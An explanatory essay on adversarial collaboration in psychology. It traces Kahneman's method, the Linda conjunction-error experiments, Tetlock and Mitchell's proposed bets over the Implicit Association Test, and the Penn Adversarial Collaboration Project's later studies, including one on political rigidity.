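# Philip Tetlock and adversarial collaboration: from Kahneman's method to the dispute over AI risk

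## Kahneman's method and how Tetlock came to it

Adversarial collaboration is research in which people who disagree jointly design a test and agree beforehand what each result would mean. They then publish the outcome together, whatever it is. Many projects use an arbiter, a neutral third party who helps the opponents agree on a design and oversees the work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for research on how people judge and choose, named the method around 2000. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has advocated it for about two decades, often in scientific disputes that are also political.

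Kahneman wanted an alternative to the usual academic quarrel in print, in which one academic publishes a critique, the target replies and the critic answers with a rejoinder. Neither side has to say in advance what evidence would count against it. In a memoir, *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003), Kahneman complained that in these exchanges "hardly anyone ever admits an error or acknowledges learning anything from the other", a passage that American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) reprints. He called this "angry science" and found it demeaning. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, he said that critics tend to caricature the target, refute the caricature's weakest argument and declare total victory. He eventually stopped answering hostile papers, which his long-time co-author Amos Tversky thought irresponsible.

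Tetlock came to the method after years of challenging experts' predictions. Since the 1980s he has run forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to well-defined events with a deadline so that an umpire can score them. His 2005 study found experts' predictions only slightly better than chance, according to Random House's notice for *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner. He then ran the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who is his life partner and research collaborator. The project entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The best of them became known as superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, including a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Roughly 70% kept that status from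 one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so luck alone does not explain their scores. Famous pundits mostly refused to take part. Tetlock (2015) pointed out in *Edge Master Class 2015* that pundits are hard to prove wrong when they use words like "could" and "might", which people take to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. His complaint is similar to Kahneman's about rejoinders, because in both cases nobody has committed to anything that could turn out wrong.

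### Kahneman's reasons, and a precedent he missed

Kahneman first attempted adversarial collaboration with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Around 1980 they were studying a visual effect and disagreed about the role of attention in it. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result would match his prediction, but within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. When she finally designed a critical test of his view and the result went her way, he did the same. Kahneman called this ability to explain away unwelcome results the "15 IQ point benefit".

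His explanation bears on every case that follows. Before the data arrive, you can reconcile your theory with an awkward result only by adding some complication to the theory, and the right complication is hard to find. So you concede, provisionally, that the result would count against you. Once you know the result, you can work backwards from it, which is much easier. People who break their commitments this way do so in good faith. They think their only mistake was failing to see that the experiment proved nothing.

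The first project Kahneman called an adversarial collaboration went more smoothly, because the opponents were friends. Kahneman had claimed that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman replied that such regret is wistful, not intense. The three ran an experiment which, by Kahneman's account, showed that everyone had been wrong, because this regret was mostly wistful but could also be intense.

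He did not know that others had already used this method. In 1988 the organisational psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had published opposite findings on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set, designed four experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. *It was science at its best*, a column by Christopher Castille for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes their method. With Locke in the room, Latham and Erez went through each other's studies looking for differences in procedure, and found some that the published articles had left out. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's simply gave them a score to reach. That difference turned out to be the main source of the conflicting results. When an experimenter explained an assigned goal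 and encouraged people to reach it, it worked as well as one they had helped to choose.

Thirteen years later, Kahneman and two co-authors announced adversarial collaboration as a new method. Locke wrote to them that the method was good but not new, and within four months the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) in which they apologized to all three predecessors.

### The Linda experiments

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), the paper that needed the erratum, is still the best example of the method. It concerns a character called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In the original studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and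 active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to "representativeness", meaning that people judge how closely Linda resembles the type and use that in place of the probability.

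Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and Kahneman's most persistent critic, held that many such errors shrink or vanish if you ask about frequencies ("of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?"). Kahneman and Tversky replied that this works when the same person judges both categories and can notice that one contains the other. The error came back when different groups judged each category. Ralph Hertwig, Gigerenzer's former student, then objected that "and" can mean a union in ordinary English, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Somebody who hears "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is adding two groups together, so giving the larger number is not an error. In Hertwig's test in Munich, people estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers *who are* active in the feminist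 movement".

The two sides then stopped writing replies and ran an experiment. Hertwig proposed a new phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought would rule out the union reading and eliminate the error. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would persist. Mellers, whom both men trusted, served as arbiter and collected the data. Each participant saw only one of the target categories. The average estimates for Linda, out of 100, were as follows.

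| Category | Experiment 1 (one extra item to judge) | Experiment 2 (no extra item) | Experiment 3 (five extra items, ranked first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined to feminists by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

The first experiment supported Kahneman over Hertwig on "and are". Both men had expected no error on "who are", but participants made it there too. But a parallel story about a bohemian dropout called James, with "Republicans" and "artists" as the categories, produced no conjunction error, and the authors suspected that the filler item participants judged alongside the target had affected the results. Hertwig proposed dropping the filler. With the target on its own, the error stayed for "and" and disappeared for "and are" and "who are", as he had first predicted.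 Kahneman then proposed using several fillers and telling participants to rank them, and the error returned for both phrases, this time for James too.

Each man got the result he wanted from the follow-up he had proposed. Kahneman later came to think that most bias enters research this way. Scientists' intuition steers them towards experiments that will suit them, even if they don't hide or massage anything. A lone researcher on either side could have published only one of the follow-ups. Together, the two raised the question of whether people compare the category with something else when they judge it, which neither camp had been arguing about.

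Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on that much but on little else. Hertwig held that the choice of filler can determine whether the error appears. In the third experiment, the fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combined category almost unchanged. He granted that ambiguity had mattered less in the first and third experiments than he had supposed, but still thought it explained the second. Kahneman considered the ambiguity theory "conclusively rejected". The result of the second experiment had completely surprised him, and he suggested that a person who looks at a single item thinks more deliberately and notices what "and are" implies. He admitted that he had thought of this explanation after seeing the data, but he listed new experiments that could prove him wrong.

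Some later evidence favours Kahneman. A preregistered replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the error again for Linda and no support for the ambiguity theory. It found no error for James, so the catalogue entry in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the outcome as mixed.

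Kahneman remembered the episode as long and at times quite unpleasant, since he and Hertwig both badly wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. The protocol that the three authors printed with their results reflects this, and much of it is there to deal with bad behaviour. The participants should look for results that would change their minds "at least to some extent", and say beforehand how they would interpret results they do not expect. The arbiter writes these predictions down so that nobody can misremember them later. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will settle nothing, and each side may then propose one more. The arbiter controls the data, rules on disagreements, limits the length of each side's closing statement and has the casting vote on where to publish. If one participant walks out, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. The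 arbiter is called neutral but has considerable power, and the method would be weak without it.

### Intuition, income and whether anyone changed their mind

Kahneman's favourite collaboration, with Gary Klein, involved no experiment. Klein studies experts such as firefighters and admires their snap judgements, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting how intuition fails. They set out to establish when an expert's intuition can be trusted. The work took six or seven years, and some colleagues on both sides did not want them to collaborate. In ShadowBox Training's *Conversations With Kahneman*, Klein remembers arriving with what he thought was a nearly final draft and hearing at the door, "I am feeling mischievous today", which meant another large rewrite. In their 2009 paper, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", they concluded that trust in an intuition should depend on how predictable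 the expert's environment is and how good a chance the expert has had to learn its regularities. Despite agreeing on this, Klein remained an admirer of experts and Kahneman a critic. Kahneman noticed that they even found different things funny, as Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic rules leading to stupid mistakes and Kahneman enjoyed watching smug experts embarrass themselves.

The income study led both sides to change their minds more. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income and then levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania found in 2021 that it keeps rising. The two published a joint paper in 2023, with Mellers again as arbiter. According to American Scientist's summary, happiness does level off, but only for the least happy 20% of people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a co-author of Kahneman's,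 judged in DT Next's *Leading by example* that both sides had been partly right and partly wrong. By signing the paper, Kahneman accepted that his well-known finding applied to only a fifth of the population, and Killingsworth accepted that he had missed a plateau.

Yet Kahneman told his Edge audience that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and offered himself as an example. He had publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after other researchers failed to replicate the studies behind it, but he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result.

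The two things are consistent if "anything that matters" means a general outlook. The income dispute was about the shape of a curve, and both men could change their minds about that without giving up a theory of human nature. The Linda dispute was more fundamental, partly because it was also about method. Kahneman admitted in the lecture that he prefers experiments in which different groups judge different items and does not take results from other designs very seriously. Hertwig had attacked that kind of experiment in his 2001 closing statement. Because they disagreed about what makes a good test, they could not have settled this by agreeing on one.

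Kahneman had stopped expecting theorists to change their minds. He hoped instead that onlookers would see which theory was developing and which was only being defended, even if the theorist never did. He also valued the civility, and said his adversaries always ended up on friendlier terms than they had started.

### From Kahneman to Tetlock

Kahneman and Tetlock had known each other for decades by then. In the late 1980s, when Tetlock was running small tournaments at Berkeley, Kahneman travelled to Chicago to urge the MacArthur Foundation to fund them. The foundation did, though with less than Tetlock wanted. Over lunch, Kahneman remarked that the average political expert would struggle to out-forecast an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock has used that reader as a benchmark ever since. In 2014 they went to Washington together to persuade intelligence officials to put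 numbers on their forecasts. The closest link between them is Mellers, who refereed Kahneman's disputes with Hertwig and Killingsworth and ran the tournament research with Tetlock. Tetlock described the division of labour as her doing the deep science and him doing the public relations.

Kahneman also tested Tetlock's best forecasters. Other researchers had found that people will pay about the same to save 2,000 migratory birds as 200,000, and Kahneman's explanation was that they respond to the image of a dying bird and ignore the number. He predicted that forecasters would likewise ignore the length of time in a question. According to *Superforecasting*, Mellers checked this by asking one group for the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months and another for the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% and 41%, which was about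 as bad as Kahneman had predicted and worse than they did on similar questions. The superforecasters said 15% and 24%, which was better than he had expected. In a later session of the class at Edge, Tetlock traced the neglect of time and the conjunction error to the same habit of swapping a hard question for an easier one.

Tetlock openly credits Kahneman for adversarial collaboration. *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off* (Berger, 2022) quotes him as saying that Kahneman "would be quick to say he didn't invent the concept", but the phrase was Kahneman's. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) quotes the 2003 memoir and cites the Linda paper as early advocacy of the method. Tetlock's own version is more demanding. In *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems*, Tetlock and Mitchell asked opponents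 to make numerical bets on the results and also to say at what point they would change their policy positions. When Tetlock began planning a project at Pennsylvania with the behavioural scientist Cory Clark in 2021, he had been recommending the method for years but, according to Clark, had never taken part in an adversarial collaboration himself.

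## The offer to implicit-bias researchers

More than a decade earlier, Tetlock had tried to set up an adversarial collaboration with psychologists who study unconscious prejudice. He and Gregory Mitchell, a law professor at the University of Virginia, made the offer in a paper that circulated as a draft before coming out in 2009. The dispute centred on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a reaction-time test that its proponents say measures biases people do not report.

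In the version about race, you use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as you can. For part of the test, White faces share a key with pleasant words such as "paradise", and Black faces share one with unpleasant words such as "sickness". Then the pairings switch. If you are quicker with the first arrangement, researchers count that as an implicit preference for White people. Tetlock and Mitchell cite proponents' figures that 78% of people show a bias on the test and 85% of White people show one against Black people. Many of those people think of themselves as egalitarian.

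By the mid-2000s, expert witnesses had relied on the idea of unconscious prejudice in dozens of class actions, including a nationwide sex-discrimination case against Wal-Mart. Some advocates wanted affirmative action plans that would end only when psychologists stopped detecting implicit bias. Tetlock and Mitchell thought the science was far too weak to justify these uses.

### What a score means

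Prejudice is only one possible reason for a slow response when Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Less familiar faces may stand out more. People who fear that the test will label them racist get worse scores. Some people are also better at switching between sorting rules. In one experiment, researchers taught participants arbitrary links between colours and sizes. Participants' scores on an IAT for those links correlated with their scores on an IAT about flowers and insects, which does not involve racial prejudice.

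Tetlock and a colleague, Hal Arkes, had also suggested that Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, and Jesse Helms, the conservative senator, might both associate Black Americans with bad things. Jackson would be thinking of discrimination, and Helms of problems he blamed on Black communities themselves. Tetlock and Mitchell knew of no reason why the two would get different scores. An experiment by Eric Uhlmann and colleagues supports them. It used invented groups, so participants could not have held an old grudge against any of them. Participants' scores were still more "negative" for the groups that the researchers described as victims of oppression.

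Tetlock and Mitchell also doubted that a person's score predicts much about their behaviour. A meta-analysis by proponents had put the correlation between IAT scores and discriminatory behaviour, broadly defined, at about .25. With a correlation that low and so many people failing, many of those who fail will never discriminate. Tetlock and Mitchell estimated how many by assuming that 30% of people are truly prejudiced, that 90% of those people fail the test, and that 70% of everybody fails it. The probability that someone who fails is prejudiced is then 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 39%, so the other 61% are falsely accused. Under their least favourable assumptions, the share falsely accused is 92%.

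The weak point in Tetlock and Mitchell's argument is the estimate that 30% of people are prejudiced, which they based on surveys. Proponents use the test because they think surveys miss most prejudice, and if the true share is higher, there are fewer false accusations. Tetlock and Mitchell answered that proponents cannot infer the true share from the test's failure rate without assuming what they have to prove.

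Employers and courts mostly needed to know whether implicit bias leads to discrimination at work, where managers often know a lot about the people they judge and have to justify their decisions. Tetlock and Mitchell found only one published study that reported a correlation between IAT scores and discrimination in hiring. The correlation appeared only when participants were told that the president of an imaginary company wanted to hire a White person. In one reanalysis, removing a single participant eliminated the correlation.

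In their view, more studies of the usual kind would not have settled the matter, because both sides could explain away results they disliked. If laboratory experiments found no bias, proponents could say that the set-up had made participants self-conscious. If studies of real companies found none, they could say that only unusually fair companies let researchers in. Skeptics could dismiss a laboratory finding of bias as artificial and attribute one from a real company to unmeasured differences in skill. Kahneman and Treisman had explained away each other's experiments in much the same way, even though their dispute did not involve a subject as politically charged as racial quotas.

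### Turning a study into a bet

Tetlock and Mitchell wanted both sides to give up these excuses, and proposed a collaboration in four phases. Participants would first admit that they are prone to the same biases as everyone else and need skeptical outsiders to catch them. Next, they would audit the evidence to establish what nobody yet knew, reanalysing data and repeating experiments where they distrusted the published account. In the third phase, they would design studies as bets on those unknowns. In the fourth, they would say how far their beliefs would have to move before they changed their position on policy.

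The bets rely on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. Its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely you think your hypothesis is than its rival before you see the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if your hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves your odds unchanged, so the two sides should look for studies whose results would have ratios as far from 1 as possible.

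Tetlock and Mitchell work through an example in which experienced managers judge ten candidates for promotion. The managers have no, some, or a lot of information about the candidates' performance. They answer to nobody, to the candidates, to a human-resources manager, or to both, which makes twelve conditions. The worst result for skeptics would be that IAT scores predict biased decisions even among the managers with the most information and the most people to answer to. Proponents would fare worst if the scores did not predict biased decisions even among managers who have no information and answer to nobody.

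A skeptic might be 80% sure that unconscious prejudice predicts nothing important in realistic settings, which means prior odds of 4:1. The skeptic agrees beforehand that the worst result for this view is four times as likely if the proponents are right, a likelihood ratio of 1:4. If that result comes in, the posterior odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the skeptic's confidence drops to 50%. A second such result, on the same terms, makes the odds 1:4, or 20%. A proponent who began 80% sure of the opposite view and accepted the same terms would rise to 94% and then 98%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 percentage points to about 18.

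Tetlock and Mitchell compared this with two models of what happens when nobody has placed a bet. In the moderate model, each side counts welcome results in full, treats the first unwelcome result as half as informative as it should, and discounts later ones even more. If "half as informative" means a ratio of 2:1 instead of 4:1, the skeptic's first loss takes them only from 80% to 67%. The camps approach each other slowly and never fully agree. In the extreme model, each side ignores unwelcome results, and the skeptic stays at 80% however many studies go against them. If the winners still count their wins, the camps move further apart with every study. Both models are illustrations, but Tetlock's earlier research gives some support to the moderate one. The social scientists he studied changed their minds by less than half as much as Bayes' rule required.

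The arithmetic is easier than getting two opponents to agree on what a result would mean and keep to that agreement afterwards. Tetlock and Mitchell expected the prospect of losing to make people more moderate before any data arrived, because anyone who made an extreme claim could lose the whole argument in one study. Under such an agreement, a skeptic who lost could not then object that accountability in the experiment was weaker than in real life. Kahneman's protocol had an arbiter to enforce these promises, but the four phases do not include one.

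### Why agreement on the facts may not be enough

Suppose the bets worked and both sides arrived at the same probability. They could still disagree about what employers should do, because some people worry more about false accusations and others about missed discrimination. Tetlock and Mitchell therefore asked each participant for a threshold of proof, the probability at which they would change their policy position, before the data came in. They cite a formula by Robert MacCoun for setting one:

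threshold = harm of a false accusation / (harm of a false accusation + harm of missed discrimination)

If a false accusation and missed discrimination are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. Someone who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad has a threshold of 0.75, and someone who thinks missed discrimination is three times as bad has a threshold of 0.25. If both believe there is a 60% chance that unconscious prejudice seriously distorts decisions at ordinary companies, the first will oppose quotas and the second will support them, though they agree on the facts. When Tetlock and Mitchell surveyed more than 300 law students in Virginia, liberals rated missed discrimination as more harmful than conservatives did, and false accusations as less harmful.

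People can also set thresholds that no result will ever cross. A skeptic can demand more certainty than even the most confident proponent has, and a proponent can demand less than the most doubtful skeptic already grants. Either could then lose every empirical argument without changing which policy they support. Tetlock and Mitchell accepted that an extreme threshold is sometimes reasonable, as in airport security, where guards search huge numbers of harmless passengers to stop one terrorist. But they wanted people to state such a threshold publicly and accept a loss of credibility for it. They also objected to anyone moving a threshold after an unfavorable result, which is easy to do if nobody has written the threshold down.

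In a footnote they concede that setting these thresholds is the job of judges and legislators. A psychologist who only runs experiments could fairly decline to name a threshold, but this is harder for psychologists who testify in lawsuits or campaign for quotas, because they are already acting on one.

### How the offer failed

Tetlock and Mitchell gave their proposal roughly a 50% chance of "proving quixotic". They thought adversarial collaboration is most feasible where people need it least, in an "epistemic heaven" of testable theories, shared methods and opponents who respect each other. They thought it least feasible, though most needed, in "epistemic hell", where camps reject each other's methods, attack each other's motives and have political allies who see any concession as weakness. They expected the method to do most good in the "murky middle", where they placed implicit bias because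 both camps said they accepted ordinary scientific rules but dismissed each other's favourite findings.

The way Tetlock and Mitchell made the offer cannot have helped. In the same paper, they declared that the strong version of their opponents' argument had no scientific support. They also said that any research programme that rejects this kind of soul-searching fails the classic tests for science, and should fail the federal courts' tests for expert evidence too. Their opponents therefore had to either refuse and be called unscientific or accept and concede that the question was open. Tetlock and Mitchell knew their candour would win no converts, but thought it would be worse to hide how deep the disagreement went.

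Jost, Rudman and colleagues (2009) replied in *The existence of implicit bias is beyond reasonable doubt*. In the subtitle, they describe the paper as a refutation of "ideological and methodological objections" and a summary of ten studies "that no manager should ignore". The topics included police shootings, medical treatment and job interviews. In one study, by Dan-Olof Rooth, recruiters in Sweden who favoured Swedes over Arabs on the IAT were less likely to offer interviews to equally qualified Arab applicants. This study was much closer to what Tetlock and Mitchell had asked for than the hiring study they had criticised, because the recruiters were doing their real jobs and differences in qualifications could not explain the gap in interview offers.

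The collaboration never happened, and in a rejoinder Tetlock and Mitchell declared it aborted but said their offer still stood. People who think the evidence already puts the matter "beyond reasonable doubt" have little reason to stake their reputations on another experiment. Tetlock and Mitchell had said in advance that they would take a failure as a sign that the debate might be "politicized beyond scientific redemption". That inference is too quick, since people can also refuse an offer because they dislike its terms or the person making it. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) later argued that the research could not support the uses people made of it, and that people should abandon the popular "meme" of implicit prejudice.

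### What later studies found

Both sides kept pooling studies. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from policy preferences to brain activity, and concluded that the IAT predicted discrimination poorly and no better than simple questionnaires. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, including the test's inventor Anthony Greenwald, found a correlation of about .10 between IAT scores and behaviour. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the test accounts for about 1% of the differences in people's behaviour. The earlier figure of .25 would have meant about 6%. Another 2019 analysis, by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, found that interventions which shifted people's scores did not shift their behaviour. The associations the test measures may be a residue of past experience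 rather than a cause of anything.

Proponents reply that small effects add up. Suppose two groups of equal size go through five successive promotions, and 50% of one group and 48% of the other succeed at each. The second group ends up with 18% fewer people at the top than the first, though nobody would notice the gap in a single decision. The arithmetic is right, but a correlation between bias scores and behavior does not establish that there is any gap to add up. People with high scores may treat Black people worse than low scorers do, but no worse than they treat White people. Tetlock and Mitchell mention a reanalysis of one early study in which participants with an anti-Black score came across as friendlier to a Black experimenter than to a White one.

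One person's IAT score varies from week to week, but a region's average is fairly steady and correlates with things like police use of lethal force against Black Americans. In 2017, Keith Payne and colleagues proposed the "Bias of Crowds" model, which explains this pattern by treating implicit bias as a property of situations more than of individuals. Connor and Evers countered in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that implicit bias is an individual trait, that the test measures it with a great deal of error, and that the error averages out across many people.

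In November 2023 the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which Tetlock co-founded at Pennsylvania, gave Paul Connor and Maximilian Primbs an award to test the model together, according to the project's *Announcements*. Primbs, whose research builds on the model, had worked with Connor and others on data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take implicit-bias tests. They found that bias against racial and ethnic minorities rises at Christmas, while bias against religious and sexual minorities falls. In an experiment that the award apparently paid for, they tested the same people at Christmas and again two weeks later, and the effects did not match those in the website's data. In *Situational Models of Implicit Bias*, Primbs attributes the mismatch to the website's self-selected volunteers and now has doubts about using averaged scores as proof that surroundings cause bias. This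 is a real concession from someone who works on situational explanations, but it does not establish Connor's view that bias is an individual trait.

Tetlock and Mitchell eventually collaborated on the main question too, with different opponents. Both co-wrote *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), as did Uhlmann, who had run the experiment with the invented groups and had also co-authored a meta-analysis with leading proponents. No one who signed the 2009 reply was a co-author. The team gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect tests, including the IAT, along with questionnaires about race and laboratory tasks designed to detect discrimination. After a correction for measurement error, the indirect tests explained about 2.5% of the variation in behaviour beyond what the questionnaires explained, which was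 about 45%.

Skeptics therefore had to accept that the indirect tests pick up something that questionnaires miss, and proponents that asking people directly works far better, even though much of the IAT's appeal came from the belief that people hide their prejudice or do not know about it. Axt and colleagues wrote that the results can be interpreted both optimistically and pessimistically.

Even the 2.5% is disputed. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critique of the preprint, objects that the statistical model's measure of implicit bias comes mainly from two nearly identical versions of the IAT. The model assumes that they share nothing except the attitude they measure. If some people are better at this sort of task, as the experiment with colours and sizes suggested, the model will count that skill as an attitude. Under a different assumption,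 the correlation between implicit and self-reported attitudes rises from .41 to about .74, which leaves much less room for a separate unconscious prejudice. Replication Index also complains that the team included no critic of the IAT trained in psychological measurement, which matters because an adversarial collaboration can only address the objections its members raise.

The collaborators did agree that the next question to study was whether the results hold in organisations where people have to account for their decisions. Tetlock and Mitchell's experiment with the managers was meant to test this.

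## The Penn project and the evidence on whether the method works

The study by Axt and colleagues was an early collaboration of the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which Tetlock and Clark founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021. They had met that January on a conference panel about political bias in psychology. Clark, who studies bias among scientists, runs the project. By September 2023 her team had helped with about 15 collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together* (2023).

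The Adversarial Collaboration Project follows Kahneman's method and asks opponents to describe each other's positions without caricature. Clark told Berger that each side has to name a result that would make it "at least slightly modify" its view. This requires much less than the numerical bets and policy thresholds Tetlock and Mitchell had wanted.

In return, the Adversarial Collaboration Project offers mediation and sometimes money. According to its *Participate* page, applicants send in the competing hypotheses, an estimate of the cost and the names of their proposed opponents, who need not have agreed yet. Early-career researchers who preregister opposing predictions can also apply for an award of up to $5,000. Clark usually mediates, with less power than Kahneman gave his arbiter. Tetlock thinks the ideal mediator would be a strong central authority who could press both sides to be reasonable,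 and describes Clark as more of a "gentle diplomat".

One of the project's funders, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, describes its goal as producing some of the decade's most talked-about social science. Progress has been slow. The Adversarial Collaboration Project's *Research* page listed nine main collaborations in late 2025, four of which were still in progress. Four others have now appeared in journals. One of the unfinished four, on whether people reason their way to what they want to believe, already had results in 2022. People were just as good at telling strong information from weak when they disliked its message, but they rated all the unwelcome information lower. Clark concluded that both sides were a little bit right and a little bit wrong.

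### Why preregistration is not enough

Psychologists had already tightened their rules by the time the project began. Many now preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, and share the data afterwards so others can check the calculations. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), Clark, Thomas Costello, Mitchell and Tetlock argue that these reforms leave a large loophole.

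To study something like prejudice or closed-mindedness, you have to choose a way to measure it, and there may be dozens of candidates. Preregistration makes it harder to run 120 analyses and report only the few that worked, but it does not stop you from choosing, before you register, the questionnaire most likely to give the answer you want. You can then follow your plan exactly and publish all your data without having run a test your theory might fail.

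Clark, Isch and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Assume a can opener* that researchers often know of other measures that are just as relevant, but avoid them or leave the results unpublished. Researchers also avoid some explanations because colleagues might shun them for raising them. The paper's examples include genetic influences on educational attainment and evolutionary accounts of sex differences. Colleagues who share a researcher's views are unlikely to object to these omissions, but a rival has good reason to propose the missing tests and explanations and to reject any test that looks rigged. The Adversarial Collaboration Project also expects people who face this scrutiny to make the most defensible version of their argument instead of the most sensational one.

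Few researchers volunteer for adversarial collaboration, so Clark and her co-authors want journals to make it part of peer review. Kahneman similarly proposed in 2003 that editors require critics and their targets to make a good-faith effort to explore their differences. Clark told Times Higher Education that the method is "annoying" because it takes time and rarely gives flashy results, but that researchers should be expected to take part when someone challenges their findings.

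Clark and Tetlock's diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy. An editor can make two opponents agree to collaborate but can't make them bargain in good faith. A reader of the Times Higher article also pointed out that the method fails in fields where consensus is so complete that nobody will argue the other side. Clark and Tetlock worry most about conformity in those fields.

### What participants said

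Isch and colleagues studied whether people who had been through an adversarial collaboration thought it was worth the effort. In spring 2022 they searched for published examples and added a few that readers had recommended or that were nearly finished. They contacted all 87 people involved in 18 projects, the oldest being Latham and Erez's from 1988. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters. Most filled in a ten-question survey and the rest gave interviews.

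Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method. Asked about personal conflict, they most often answered that there had been none. The arbiters may have helped, since they described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads. Most respondents rated the result as better than their other work, and nobody rated it as worse. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those would want the right opponent or question.

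About 34% of respondents reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. No one said the results had favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Perhaps these projects rarely produce a clear loser, or perhaps the losers did not reply. Some respondents may also have lost without thinking so, as Kahneman's experience with Treisman would suggest.

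The survey's biggest weakness is that nobody who had abandoned a collaboration responded. Isch and colleagues had identified only one failed project, whose members gave up on a joint paper and published separately. Most failures probably never become public. The survey therefore cannot show how often collaborations break down, and people who finished one are the least likely to report a bitter fight. Respondents were also rating the quality of their own papers, and two of the researchers surveying them had founded a project to promote the method.

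The less flattering answers are easier to trust. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not called for it. Many participants came away more skeptical of behavioural science in general. The arbiters had watched each team propose the design it would have used on its own, and could see how those designs would have led to confident, contradictory findings. Their observations directly support the argument about favourable tests, though they come from only three people.

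### Are conservatives more rigid?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are more closed-minded than liberals. Some say they are, others say both sides resist unwelcome facts about equally, and others say people at both extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together a team that included people who had published in support of each view. Tetlock was a co-author, and the Penn project helped fund the work.

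The team first listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each adversary rated all of them separately, and then they met and threw out any that even one person considered flawed or politically loaded. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

To keep the test fair, the researchers wrote pairs of political statements with opposite slants and tried them out on about 2,000 people. One pair consisted of the claims that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants saw one statement from each pair and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read supporting evidence, attributed to a university or another source that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, and rated the statement again. Participants who shifted less towards the evidence were counted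 as more rigid. A moderator who had not helped design the study analysed the data.

The team ran two preregistered studies with 6,181 people in total, and recruited extra participants from the far left and far right for the second. On a scale from −100 to 100, liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7 in the first study, and by 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. Across both studies, people who placed themselves one standard deviation further to the right moved about one point less. People who were one standard deviation more extreme, in either direction, moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. When the team measured conservatism by people's feelings about issues such as abortion, instead of by how they labeled themselves, it was no longer linked to smaller shifts.

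All the adversaries accepted these numbers, but they could still disagree about what they meant. With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the interpretation depends heavily on how big an effect must be to count. The team had deliberately not set a threshold beforehand, reasoning that any cut-off would be arbitrary and that earlier studies offered no suitable benchmark. Bowes and colleagues admit that believers in right-wing rigidity can cite the effect's consistent direction, while believers in symmetry can cite its closeness to zero. Tetlock and Mitchell had designed their bets to prevent this kind of outcome.

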